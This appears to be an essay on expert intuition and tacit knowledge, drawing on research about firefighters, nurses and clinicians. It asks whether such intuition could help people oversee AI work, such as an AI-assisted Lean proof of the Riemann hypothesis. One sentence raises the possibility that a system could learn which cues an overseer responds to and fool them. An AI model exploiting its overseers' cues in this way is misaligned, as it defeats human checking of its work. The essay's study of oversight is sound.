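# Expert Intuition That Cannot Be Explained, and Whether It Could Help People Oversee AI

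## What it means to judge well without being able to say why

Expert intuition is the ability of some experienced people to judge a case well without being able to say why. The usual examples are nurses who sense an infection early, workers who sort day-old chicks by sex, and mathematicians who believe a theorem before anyone has proved it. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how far other people should rely on such judgements. The disagreement now also matters in practice, because AI systems produce work that no person can fully follow, and someone still has to decide whether to use it.

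A recent case comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers: all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane. Alpöge posted a four-page note and no paper, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recounts. The proof itself was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Written out for people it would fill about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge had first put the figure above 250,000, and later called that a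 joke.)

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, then had to decide whether to accept the proof. That made them overseers, meaning people who must accept, reject or correct what an AI system produces. They accepted it within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds. Experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in different programming languages, passed the exported proof. People used their own judgement mainly at the start, to vet a statement short enough for an expert to read. None of the four grounds requires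 anyone to know why the hypothesis is true.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human being can reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician can confirm the result with full certainty. The checkers are a good answer to the objection about certainty, but they don't address the one about understanding and responsibility.

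Most AI work has no proof checker. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described using Claude for much of the work of moving Bun, a large set of tools for running JavaScript, to another programming language. The change added more than a million lines of code. Willison (2026) listed what could justify merging so much unread code: a test suite with a million assertions, adversarial review, and fixing the process that generates the code when something breaks. Such tests are strong evidence, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. An overseer assessing a research plan or strategic advice may not even have tests, and would then have to rely on their own judgement of an argument too long or too strange to follow. It is an open question whether training could make that judgement any good.

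### Knowing more than one can tell

An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind on its own, without awareness of the evidence that prompted it. Tacit knowledge is a wider category, covering any knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, whether or not anyone could. Knowledge is articulable if someone can state it in words that another person could apply or check. Articulable knowledge can still be hard to grasp. Every step of Alpöge's proof is written in the code, and a patient reader could check any one of them, but nobody can take in the whole proof. Expert intuition has the opposite problem, because the expert grasps the whole but cannot state the steps.

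The phrase most often quoted on this subject, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension*, by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had given examples a few years earlier. A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride without trouble. Medical students learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but cannot use this knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. We can pick out a friend at a glance, even though any description we gave would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, and even then the composite served only as one clue among others.

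Polanyi explained such judgment by distinguishing what a person attends to from what he relies on. A doctor making a diagnosis attends to the disease and relies on many small signs of it, as a batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat. Polanyi called awareness of the whole focal and awareness of the particulars subsidiary. A person cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once, so a batsman who looks at his bat misses the stroke. On this account, knowledge is tacit to the extent that the person cannot tell which particulars he is relying on.

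A person who cannot explain a skill may still be conscious of the particulars it relies on. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but could not state the principles that keep him upright. Psychologists are often less careful about the difference between tacit and unconscious knowledge. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011), a survey of the field, uses both terms for knowledge that shows in what people do but that they lack conscious access to. The distinction matters for anyone who wants to question an expert, because a person can at least try to describe what he is dimly aware of.

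### Has not said, cannot say, nobody could say

When an expert says she cannot explain a judgement, a listener may conclude that she has not stated her rule, that she cannot state it, or that nobody could. These claims differ greatly in strength, and writers on intuition easily confuse them.

The sociologist Harry Collins draws the clearest distinctions between kinds of tacit knowledge. His first paper, in 1974, dealt with how scientists learned to build a new type of laser. Much of what they needed to learn from one another was tacit only because somebody was keeping a secret or had not realised what the other laboratory needed to know. Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, and a good interviewer could extract most of it, a bit at a time. His example of somatic tacit knowledge, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, is balancing on a bicycle. The rider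 cannot describe how the body does it, but science can in principle find out. Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to make explicit. Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the standard and still be acceptable, because that depends on the baker's community. He holds that nobody can make such knowledge explicit as far as we can foresee, though he leaves open that some genius may manage it tomorrow.

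He also observes that all of these kinds of knowledge feel the same to the person who has them, and that they mostly occur together. An expert's sense that she cannot explain her judgment is therefore poor evidence that no explanation exists.

Polanyi describes an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. They could not state the rule, though the experimenters who wrote it could. But researchers can also mistake silence for inability. Dienes, in *Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure*, points out that people may keep back a rule they only half trust, or may not mention the remembered examples they actually went by because they think the experimenter wants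 to hear about rules.

An overseer's next step depends on why the expert hasn't explained her judgment. If she could explain it but hasn't, the overseer can ask better questions. If she can't, someone else may find the rule behind her judgments by observing her, as researchers do when they study athletes' movements. If nobody could explain it, the overseer has only her track record to go on.

Polanyi would have resisted such a neat division. He thought every explanation leaves something for the pupil to work out, because definitions of things in the world ultimately rely on pointing at examples, and the pupil has to discover what the examples have in common. If he was right, judgements can be explained to a greater or lesser degree, and the useful question is whether a particular explanation gives a particular listener enough to check the judgement.

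### Knowing that and knowing why

Polanyi held that awareness of the particulars can range from full consciousness to none at all. Collins thinks it is a mistake to study knowledge through human experience. Psychologists have a more exact vocabulary for what a person is aware of knowing, developed for experiments on learning. In the standard task, people spend a few minutes looking at strings of letters, such as MVXVV, generated by a complex set of rules called an artificial grammar. The experimenter does not reveal the rules. The participants then sort new strings by whether they obey the rules, and typically get about 65% right, where guessing would give 50%.

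*Measuring unconscious knowledge* (Dienes and Scott, 2005) separates two kinds of knowledge that the participants must have. Structural knowledge is knowledge of the features or rules that make a string fit, for example that a string can start with M. Judgement knowledge is the knowledge that a particular string fits. Either kind may be conscious or unconscious, and the paper counts knowledge as conscious when the person is aware of having it.

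Someone who knowingly applies a rule has both conscious judgement knowledge and conscious structural knowledge. Someone who believes she is guessing, but scores above chance, is conscious of neither. Intuition, in the sense that matters for expert judgement, is conscious judgement knowledge without conscious structural knowledge, as when a person knows that a string fits but has no idea why. Native speakers of a language are in this position most of the day. They can be sure that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to name the rule it breaks.

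To measure the difference, Dienes and Scott had participants mark the basis of every answer as a guess, an intuition, a rule they could state if asked, a memory of the training strings, or something they had known beforehand. "Intuition" meant that they had some confidence in the answer but no idea why it was right. A confidence rating can't replace this measure because, as Dienes notes in the later paper, a person who is sure that a string is grammatical may or may not be aware of what makes it so. Similarly, a colleague who knows that a radiologist is confident a shadow is a tumour still doesn't know whether the radiologist could defend the diagnosis.

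People who had learned nothing could still mark "intuition" for every answer. Dienes and Scott could conclude that people had knowledge only because the answers marked "intuition" were right more often than chance, and they could establish that only because they had the answer key. An intuition that amounts to knowledge may feel the same as one that does not, so someone has to check how often the answers are right.

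### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how well a person judges, and the same person can score well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of their judgements that prove right. Of 100 judgements that a well-calibrated person makes at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right cases from wrong ones, whatever confidence the person states.

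Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and three overseers each state how likely each answer is to be right.

| Overseer | Stated chance that the answer is right | Answers rated this way | Of these, actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 95% | 80 | 80 |
| Ben | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Carla | 98% | 50 | 49 |
| Carla | 62% | 50 | 31 |

Anna always states the base rate, the share of right answers in the whole batch. She is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for finding the 20 wrong answers. Ben is poorly calibrated, since none of the answers he rated at 60% were right. But his discrimination is perfect, so anyone who has seen his record can accept the answers he rates at 95% and reject the rest. Carla is calibrated and also partly separates right answers from wrong ones, with 19 of the 20 wrong answers in her lower group. Relabelling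 Ben's numbers would easily fix his calibration, but it can't make Anna's ratings useful because she gives every answer the same number.

Real data can resemble Anna's. In their second experiment, Dienes and Scott trained 80 volunteers on the letter strings and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The volunteers got 66% right. Their average confidence was 69% when they were right and 66% when they were wrong. Overall, confidence was within a few points of accuracy, so the volunteers seemed well calibrated, although they got 57% right on answers they rated at 50%, a pure guess. But their ratings were a very weak guide to which of their answers were right. The three-point gap was statistically reliable but hardly large enough to act on.

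### Three views and what divides them

There are three competing views on how far to trust a judgement that an expert cannot explain. The first is that expert intuition is a form of recognition. Experts remember patterns from long experience, and a new case brings one of them to mind, so people such as firefighters and nurses deserve trust because they have that experience. The second, more cautious view is that experts deserve trust only if they have practised in a predictable environment, where cues (features that carry information about the answer) are stably related to outcomes and people find out whether their past judgements were right. The third and most demanding view is that a judgement others will rely on must come with reasons they can examine.

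In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. They also concede that mathematicians' own proofs are often incomplete and full of tacit assumptions. This complicates their position, because a journal article with gaps can pass their test while 17 million lines with no gaps fail it. Their test must therefore require reasons that a trained community can take in, rather than completeness, and the community's training is itself partly tacit.

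Much of the disagreement among the three views depends on facts. If people could state every rule they learn, and have only failed to do so, an overseer can demand reasons everywhere and lose little. If people do learn rules they cannot state, it matters whether feedback alone can teach them to judge reliably when nobody explains the cues. It also matters whether feeling right shows that an expert is right, since an expert who works by recognition has to know when to trust it. Mathematics and physics provide a way to test this, because a later proof or experiment can settle whether an early conviction was correct.

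Intuition is harder to rely on when overseeing AI. An expert whose intuition is reliable on honest cases may be fooled by someone who has learned which cues the expert responds to. An overseer of a superhuman system, one that outperforms the best people at the task, would also need intuitions that no human teacher has. The closest existing test of whether people can acquire such intuitions comes from Go and chess players who study with AI programs. Even if these players can acquire them, no experiment settles whether a person who reliably senses that an answer is right, but can say nothing more about it, has understood the answer.

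## The view that expert intuition is recognition

The view that experts work by recognising patterns from past cases grew out of research on chess, which Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves in a position, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon argued in 1973 that the difference was largely perceptual. They estimated that chess masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them find a good move without calculating everything that might follow. Strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn this many patterns.

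Simon later generalised this into a definition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, which provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. On this account, a nurse senses that a baby is gravely ill in the same way that a small child sees that an animal is a dog. The child can't list the features that separate dogs from cats, but nobody distrusts her judgement for that reason. Simon's definition therefore explains how an expert can be right but unable to give reasons, without treating intuition as mysterious.

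### How fire commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how people make decisions when they have seconds to act and lives are at stake. In 1985 he and two colleagues interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then reconstructed the timeline and went through it again, asking at each decision point what the officer had seen, what he was trying to achieve and what other options he had considered. The interviews took about two hours each and covered 32 incidents and 156 decision points in total.

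The commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of the 156 decision points, though the researchers had expected them to save time under pressure by comparing only two options. At 127 of the points, they recognised a familiar type of situation and responded in the typical way for it, usually in under a minute. Many didn't feel they had made decisions at all.

Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. It has these steps:

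1. The commander recognises what type of situation this is. That tells him which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and what people normally do.
2. He takes the most typical action as his first candidate.
3. If there is time, he imagines carrying it out in this particular place, looking for anything that could go wrong.
4. If the action works in his imagination, he orders it. If it has a flaw he tries to mend it, and if he can't, he drops it and takes the next most typical action.

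He never lines up the options side by side. He stops at the first one that seems workable, which Simon called satisficing.

One rescue shows the steps in order. A semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging on the metal supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front and she was lying face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that it would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind with a single buckle, and he sent for one. He had reached this decision in less than a minute. But the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy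 coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a plain rope to her wrists.

An expert can also recognize that something is wrong before he knows what it is. One officer led his men into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they normally do. If so, people may be able to detect trouble in work they don't fully understand, provided they know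 well enough what normal work looks like.

The same study describes a fire that broke out when a huge oil tank ruptured at a pumping station in midwinter. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over options for two days and set aside a third to plan. "Our heads were like stone," one recalled. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had fought such fires and saw at once what to do. This is what the recognition view predicts, because the chiefs' skill, though real, consisted of knowing particular kinds of fire and was of little help with another kind.

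The fireground study's figure of about 80% probably overstates how common recognition is. The researchers counted a decision point wherever at least two options had existed, and when the officer could think of only one, they sometimes suggested another. Each of these cases raised the share of decisions made without comparison. The study also included trivial decisions. In *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), Klein reported lower figures from later work. When his team counted only the non-routine decisions of fire commanders, experts relied on recognition in 58% of them and novices in 46%. The share was 60% among design engineers, who were under no time pressure, and 42% among tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training. Recognition is common among experienced people, but they also compare options fairly often when a case is hard.

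### The nurses who could not say how they knew

Klein's interviews became the basis of the critical decision method, one of several techniques known together as cognitive task analysis. These techniques use semi-structured interviews to try to recover the cues and strategies behind a skilled judgement. The interviewer asks about one real incident and keeps returning to what the expert saw, expected and did at each point, rather than asking for a general theory of the job, which the expert may not have.

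The best-known use of the method was a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, which Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter published in 1993. The nurses could detect that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection even before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter took them through specific incidents and recovered a range of cues and patterns. According to Kahneman and Klein, some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In related work, Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a programme that taught new nurses the early signs. The programme spread widely through the profession.

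So the nurses' silence did not mean that nobody could state what they knew. They needed someone to ask in the right way.

A companion study gives a closer look at what such interviews produce. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, applied the method to necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns that killed 20–40% of the babies who developed it. The early signs are hard to read because nearly all of them also turn up in babies who don't have the disease. Nursing textbooks listed the signs without separating early from late ones. The nurses, it turned out, relied on combinations:

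| What the nurse finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and watches for more |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity | Usually alerts a doctor or the charge nurse, so that feeding can stop |
| Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen | Calls the doctor immediately |

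A student could learn this table in an afternoon, though she would still have to learn what counts as a worrying change in a particular baby. One of the infection cues on Militello's list is the "look of the baby", which is what we would like the nurses to explain. Official guidance has the same gap. NICE's *Risk factors and clinical indicators* (2021), part of the British guidelines on infection in newborns, lists among its specific signs that the baby "appears ill to a healthcare professional". The interviews put much of the nurses' knowledge into words, but some of it is still a judgement that only a trained person can make.

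### The Dreyfus brothers' stronger claim

Simon's chess patterns could in principle be written out as a very long list of rules for what to consider when a certain pattern appears. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked in operations research, denied that expertise is anything like such a list. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force, and later in their book *Mind over Machine*, they described five stages a learner passes through: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise.

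A novice driver follows rules that require no experience, such as slowing to 20 miles an hour for a bend. With practice he starts to respond to features of the situation, and then to choose a goal and plan around it. The proficient driver feels that he is going too fast but still has to decide what to do about it. The expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide. The Dreyfus brothers thought that the expert has stopped using rules, rather than learned to run through them faster or unconsciously, and that a learner who clings to rules will never get past competence.

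Nursing researchers took up the scheme enthusiastically. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses based on interviews and close observation, distinguished four levels of practice, from advanced beginner upwards, and concluded that nurses at different levels "literally live in different clinical worlds". They notice different things and see different things as calling for action. This finding fits the Dreyfus account, but it fits Simon's equally well, since he would also expect a person with more stored patterns to notice more.

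The neonatal study is a better test. If experts had left rules behind altogether, close questioning should recover little beyond the textbook rules they started with. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter recovered cues that were not in the textbooks, and others could then teach those cues. This is strong evidence against the idea that expert knowledge can't be broken into parts and passed on in words, but it does not prove that the nurses were following rules at the bedside. The brothers could say that the interviewers had described the skill from outside, as science can describe a cyclist's balance. They could also point to the "look of the baby". But they would then concede most of what would matter to an outsider. Someone deciding whether to trust a nurse needs to know whether anyone can state what she is responding to, and cares much less about whether she is applying a rule.

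Researchers also disagree about whether experts stop deliberating. The psychologists Gobet and Chassy objected that there is no evidence for distinct stages and that chess experts often search ahead slowly and deliberately. Defenders of the Dreyfus brothers reply that the account always allowed experts to reflect on their intuitions, and Stuart Dreyfus argued that chess is a poor guide to other skills because a future position on the board is as clear to the player as the present one. But Klein's commanders also imagined how events would unfold in burning buildings. His model includes a deliberate step, which is needed to explain the overpass rescue.

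### Memory and reputation as evidence

None of this research measured how often the experts were right. Klein and colleagues said they were studying how commanders decide, not whether they decide correctly, and they came across some errors of judgement. They offered their interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

The nursing interviews have the same limitation. Militello asked each nurse for a case in which she had rightly suspected the disease, a false alarm, and a case she had missed. Asking for failures was good practice, but a few remembered failures can't yield an error rate. That would require a record of every alarm a nurse raised and every infection that developed. *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis* reports a count of this kind. Clinicians looked at recordings of babies' vital signs and judged which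 babies had developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They typically identified 53% of the babies who had and correctly cleared 80% of those who had not. Advanced neonatal nurse practitioners did better than other groups. The clinicians saw only graphs, so the result can't be applied to a nurse at the bedside, but it suggests that stories of remarkable catches are a poor guide to how many cases are missed.

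Interviews also depend on memory, and the person remembering usually knows how things turned out. The officer in the basement fire told his story after learning where the fire had been. The researchers supplied the explanation that he had noticed a mismatch, and nothing he said in the interview could have proved it wrong. Klein's claim that commanders don't compare options has a similar weakness. He conceded in the 1993 book that they might have been comparing them unconsciously, but said the burden of proof lay with anyone who thought so. That reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether they were.

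Kahneman and Klein accept that people often cannot accurately explain their own decisions, so they use what people say in interviews to infer the real cues. An inferred cue then has to be tested on new cases. Agreement from nurses at a second hospital is only a weak test, since a whole profession can share a mistaken belief. Better results among people who learn the cues are stronger evidence. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reports that at a children's hospital, training built from interviews improved both doctors' recognition of sepsis and their patients' outcomes. This result shows that the training as a whole worked, but not that the original experts had used every cue in it.

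Researchers in this tradition mostly rely on colleagues' opinions to decide who counts as an expert. For the bowel disease study, managers nominated 14 nurses with at least five years in intensive care, and Militello compared them with five nurses who had between one and three years. She was surprised to find few differences in how the two groups assessed babies, and suggested that two years may be long enough to learn the skill. The managers may also have chosen nurses for something other than skill, such as seniority or a confident manner, or five nurses may have been too few to reveal a difference.

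Colleagues can often judge who is skilled. When firefighters say that a fire would not have spread so far under a different captain, they have seen both captains at work. But such comparisons only rank people within a profession. They can't show that its best members are good enough to rely on, and in some professions even the most respected people predict badly. Klein came to agree with Kahneman that recognition deserves trust only where the environment has reliable cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them.

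## The view that intuition must be earned in a predictable environment

Daniel Kahneman studied the failures of expert judgement, working in a sceptical tradition that began with the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared trained people's forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasters were mostly clinical psychologists, predicting outcomes such as success at college, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study, as Kahneman and Klein recount. Meehl thought this was partly because the clinicians neglected base rates. For example, someone absorbed in the details of one prisoner's life can easily forget how many similar prisoners reoffend.

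Later research mostly supports Meehl. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies, largely from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. It is therefore a slight exaggeration to say that formulas beat experts, since they tie about half the time. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, and even a tie is some evidence against the view that long experience gives clinicians special insight into the individual case.

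### How a model of a clinician can beat the clinician

In a study published in 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Each of the 861 patients had a profile of 11 scores and a diagnosis that other people had made independently. Goldberg built a model of each clinician by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that clinician's judgements. He then compared the model's accuracy with the clinician's on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

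This is surprising because Goldberg fitted each model to the clinician's judgements, not to the true diagnoses, so it could not have learned anything about psychosis that the clinician did not know. But the model always gives the same answer to the same profile, and people don't. Suppose a clinician's judgements consist of a stable rule plus random scatter. Then, writing r for a correlation:

r(judgements, truth) = r(rule, truth) × r(judgements, rule)

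If a clinician's rule correlates 0.40 with the truth, and her judgements correlate 0.75 with that rule, her judgements will correlate only 0.30 with the truth. The predictions of a model that applies her rule consistently will correlate 0.40 with the truth.

The equation leaves out her departures from the rule, as if they carried no information. Clinicians would usually defend these departures as insight into a particular patient. If that insight had improved their judgements more than random scatter harmed them, removing both would have made the models less accurate than the clinicians. Kahneman and Klein think the clinicians' inconsistency is the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result, and a later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found the same effect across many kinds of judgement.

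Goldberg's method also turned each clinician's way of judging, or most of what was useful in it, into 11 numbers that anyone could apply, without the clinicians having to explain their judgments.

### The illusion of validity

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After observing candidates in field tests and interviewing them, he felt strongly that he knew each one and could tell how well they would do in training and in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but the feeling did not go away. Kahneman called it the illusion of validity. The figures may have had so little effect on his conviction because they described whole groups, while his conviction came from the candidate in front of him.

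Experts can also know the right rule and still follow a wrong intuition. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and research methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would want in realistic situations. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules that would have corrected them. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to calculate their sample sizes instead.

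### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together, but after several years they had found surprisingly little to disagree about. Both accepted Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, and their two conditions for skilled intuition follow from it. The environment must offer valid cues, because otherwise there is nothing to recognise. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues.

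In their sense, an environment has high validity when cues that someone could objectively identify have stable relationships to what happens next. The expert doesn't need to know what the cues are. A burning building very likely gives early signs that it is about to collapse. A share probably gives no public sign that it is about to rise, because traders would already have acted on the sign and moved the price. An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker counts as one because players can learn which bets are favourable, even though they will lose many of them.

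Long-range political forecasting is Kahneman and Klein's main example of an environment with almost no validity. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions about political and economic events and waited to see which came true. His results, published in 2005, showed that the experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task is impossible. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argue, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody could have known how.

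Even where valid cues exist, people need practice and quick, unambiguous feedback to learn them. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours of practice, but a child needs far less to tell dogs from cats and can learn without seeing thousands of either. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may have valid cues available, but they have had no chance to learn them.

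On this view, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right. People who lack skill still have intuitions. When asked to guess the final grades of a student who read fluently at the age of four, most people immediately think of grades about as impressive as the early reading. They have answered an easier question without noticing, and the answer feels no different from a skilled one. Confidence also tends to depend on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is, so a few weak and redundant facts can produce a very firm opinion. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to judge an intuition by the environment it came from and by the expert's history of learning there.

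The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studied. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. Klein and Kahneman suggest that people in such jobs learn the limits of their expertise because they get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes.

### Misleading feedback and uneven skill

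The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked environment" for one where experience leads people to the wrong intuitions. He illustrated it with a story from the writer Lewis Thomas about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients. He infected the patients he had picked out, and their illness seemed to prove him right.

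The physician seemed to meet both conditions, since he had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but he was causing the illnesses that confirmed his hunches. Milder versions of this problem arise wherever an expert's judgement affects what happens next. A college admissions officer could follow the career of every student she admitted, but she would never find out how the applicants she rejected would have done, so she couldn't know whether she had turned away better ones. Feedback therefore has to show what would have happened whatever the expert had decided, as well as being quick and clear.

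The same person can have real skill at one task and none at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. They draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who gathered evidence on how well experienced people perform in different occupations:

| What Shanteau found | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
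| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau thought that expertise was more likely where outcomes are predictable, people have experience and good feedback, and the thing being judged does not change. A soil sample, for example, stays the same while a soil judge examines it. Court judges and personnel selectors often have to predict what someone will do months or years later, and may never learn what happened.

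Professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors who are good with hard data, such as the money a company's customers owe it, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging a firm's commercial prospects, but this does not qualify her to say that its shares are underpriced, because the price may already reflect those prospects. She and her clients will find it hard to tell where her expertise ends, and her success at judging firms makes her more confident about judging share prices.

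### The conditions applied to a hospital doctor

Kahneman and Klein class medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, but by their own argument a whole profession is too large a unit. Consider four things that a hospital doctor may have to judge:

| Task | Are there valid cues? | Can the doctor learn them? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a patient on the ward is getting worse | Usually, because the body shows signs before a crisis | Yes. She sees many patients and usually finds out within hours or days |
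| Telling which sore throats need antibiotics | Some, but the signs overlap | Poorly. Most patients recover either way and do not come back |
| Diagnosing a rare disease | Often very good ones, if she orders the right test | Poorly. She may see one case in her career |
| Predicting which patients will attempt suicide | Weak ones, for a rare event | Very poorly. Feedback is slow, and her own efforts to prevent an attempt hide whether she was right |

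The doctor's unease about the patient on the ward deserves attention even if she can't explain it. For sore throats, though, a formula that combines the signs is likely to do better than her impression. Grove and colleagues found that formulas had a large advantage on tasks that included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. Formulas will also often be wrong about suicide attempts, but they make some use of weak cues and apply them consistently.

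She cannot have learned to recognise the rare disease, but she may recognise that the patient fits none of the patterns she knows. Klein regards this ability to spot an anomaly as a mark of genuine expertise. Although she cannot diagnose the disease by intuition, noticing the anomaly can alert her to stop relying on intuition and start a deliberate search.

### Is the account circular?

I left success rates out of the table above, and a sceptic might ask whether anyone can judge an environment's validity without first looking at them.

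One objection is that this view is circular, because it says experts succeed where validity is high and then uses their success as evidence of high validity. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they discuss Tetlock, because they take the experts' consistent failure as a sign that the problem lay in the environment. They also concede that the outcome was not obvious when Tetlock began. Shanteau's lists cannot settle the matter, since he already knew how well people in each occupation performed when he looked for what set the occupations apart.

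Researchers can measure validity without looking at experts. If a formula fitted to old cases predicts new ones, the cues it uses are valid, however badly the experts perform. A formula's failure is much weaker evidence that valid cues are absent, because there may be some that nobody has thought to include. Tetlock's 2005 results also left open the possibility of valid cues in politics. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, describes a select group of people who forecast world events with skill, so politics does contain some valid cues, at least about the near future.

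It is easier to test whether an expert is consistent, because the researcher doesn't need to know the right answers. The researcher can show the expert the same case twice, some weeks apart and mixed in with others. An expert who often contradicts herself can't be very accurate, whatever the environment is like. Passing the test doesn't prove that she is skilled, though, because people can be consistently wrong.

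Validity can be measured independently, but the two conditions are not equally informative. The claim that skill requires valid cues is nearly true by definition, since anyone who reliably predicts an outcome must be responding to something that carries information about it. The claim that valid cues and good feedback will eventually produce skill is bolder, and baseball scouts are a difficult case for it. Kahneman and Klein say that scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's looks. A defender could reply that the scouts' feedback must have been poor, or that they lacked talent, which the claim also requires. But if defenders can reply this way after every failure, no evidence could count against the claim. The conditions are therefore more useful for ruling experts out than for certifying them. There is no reason to trust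 an expert on intuition alone if she has never found out whether she was right, and even years of good feedback don't remove the need to test her.

### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

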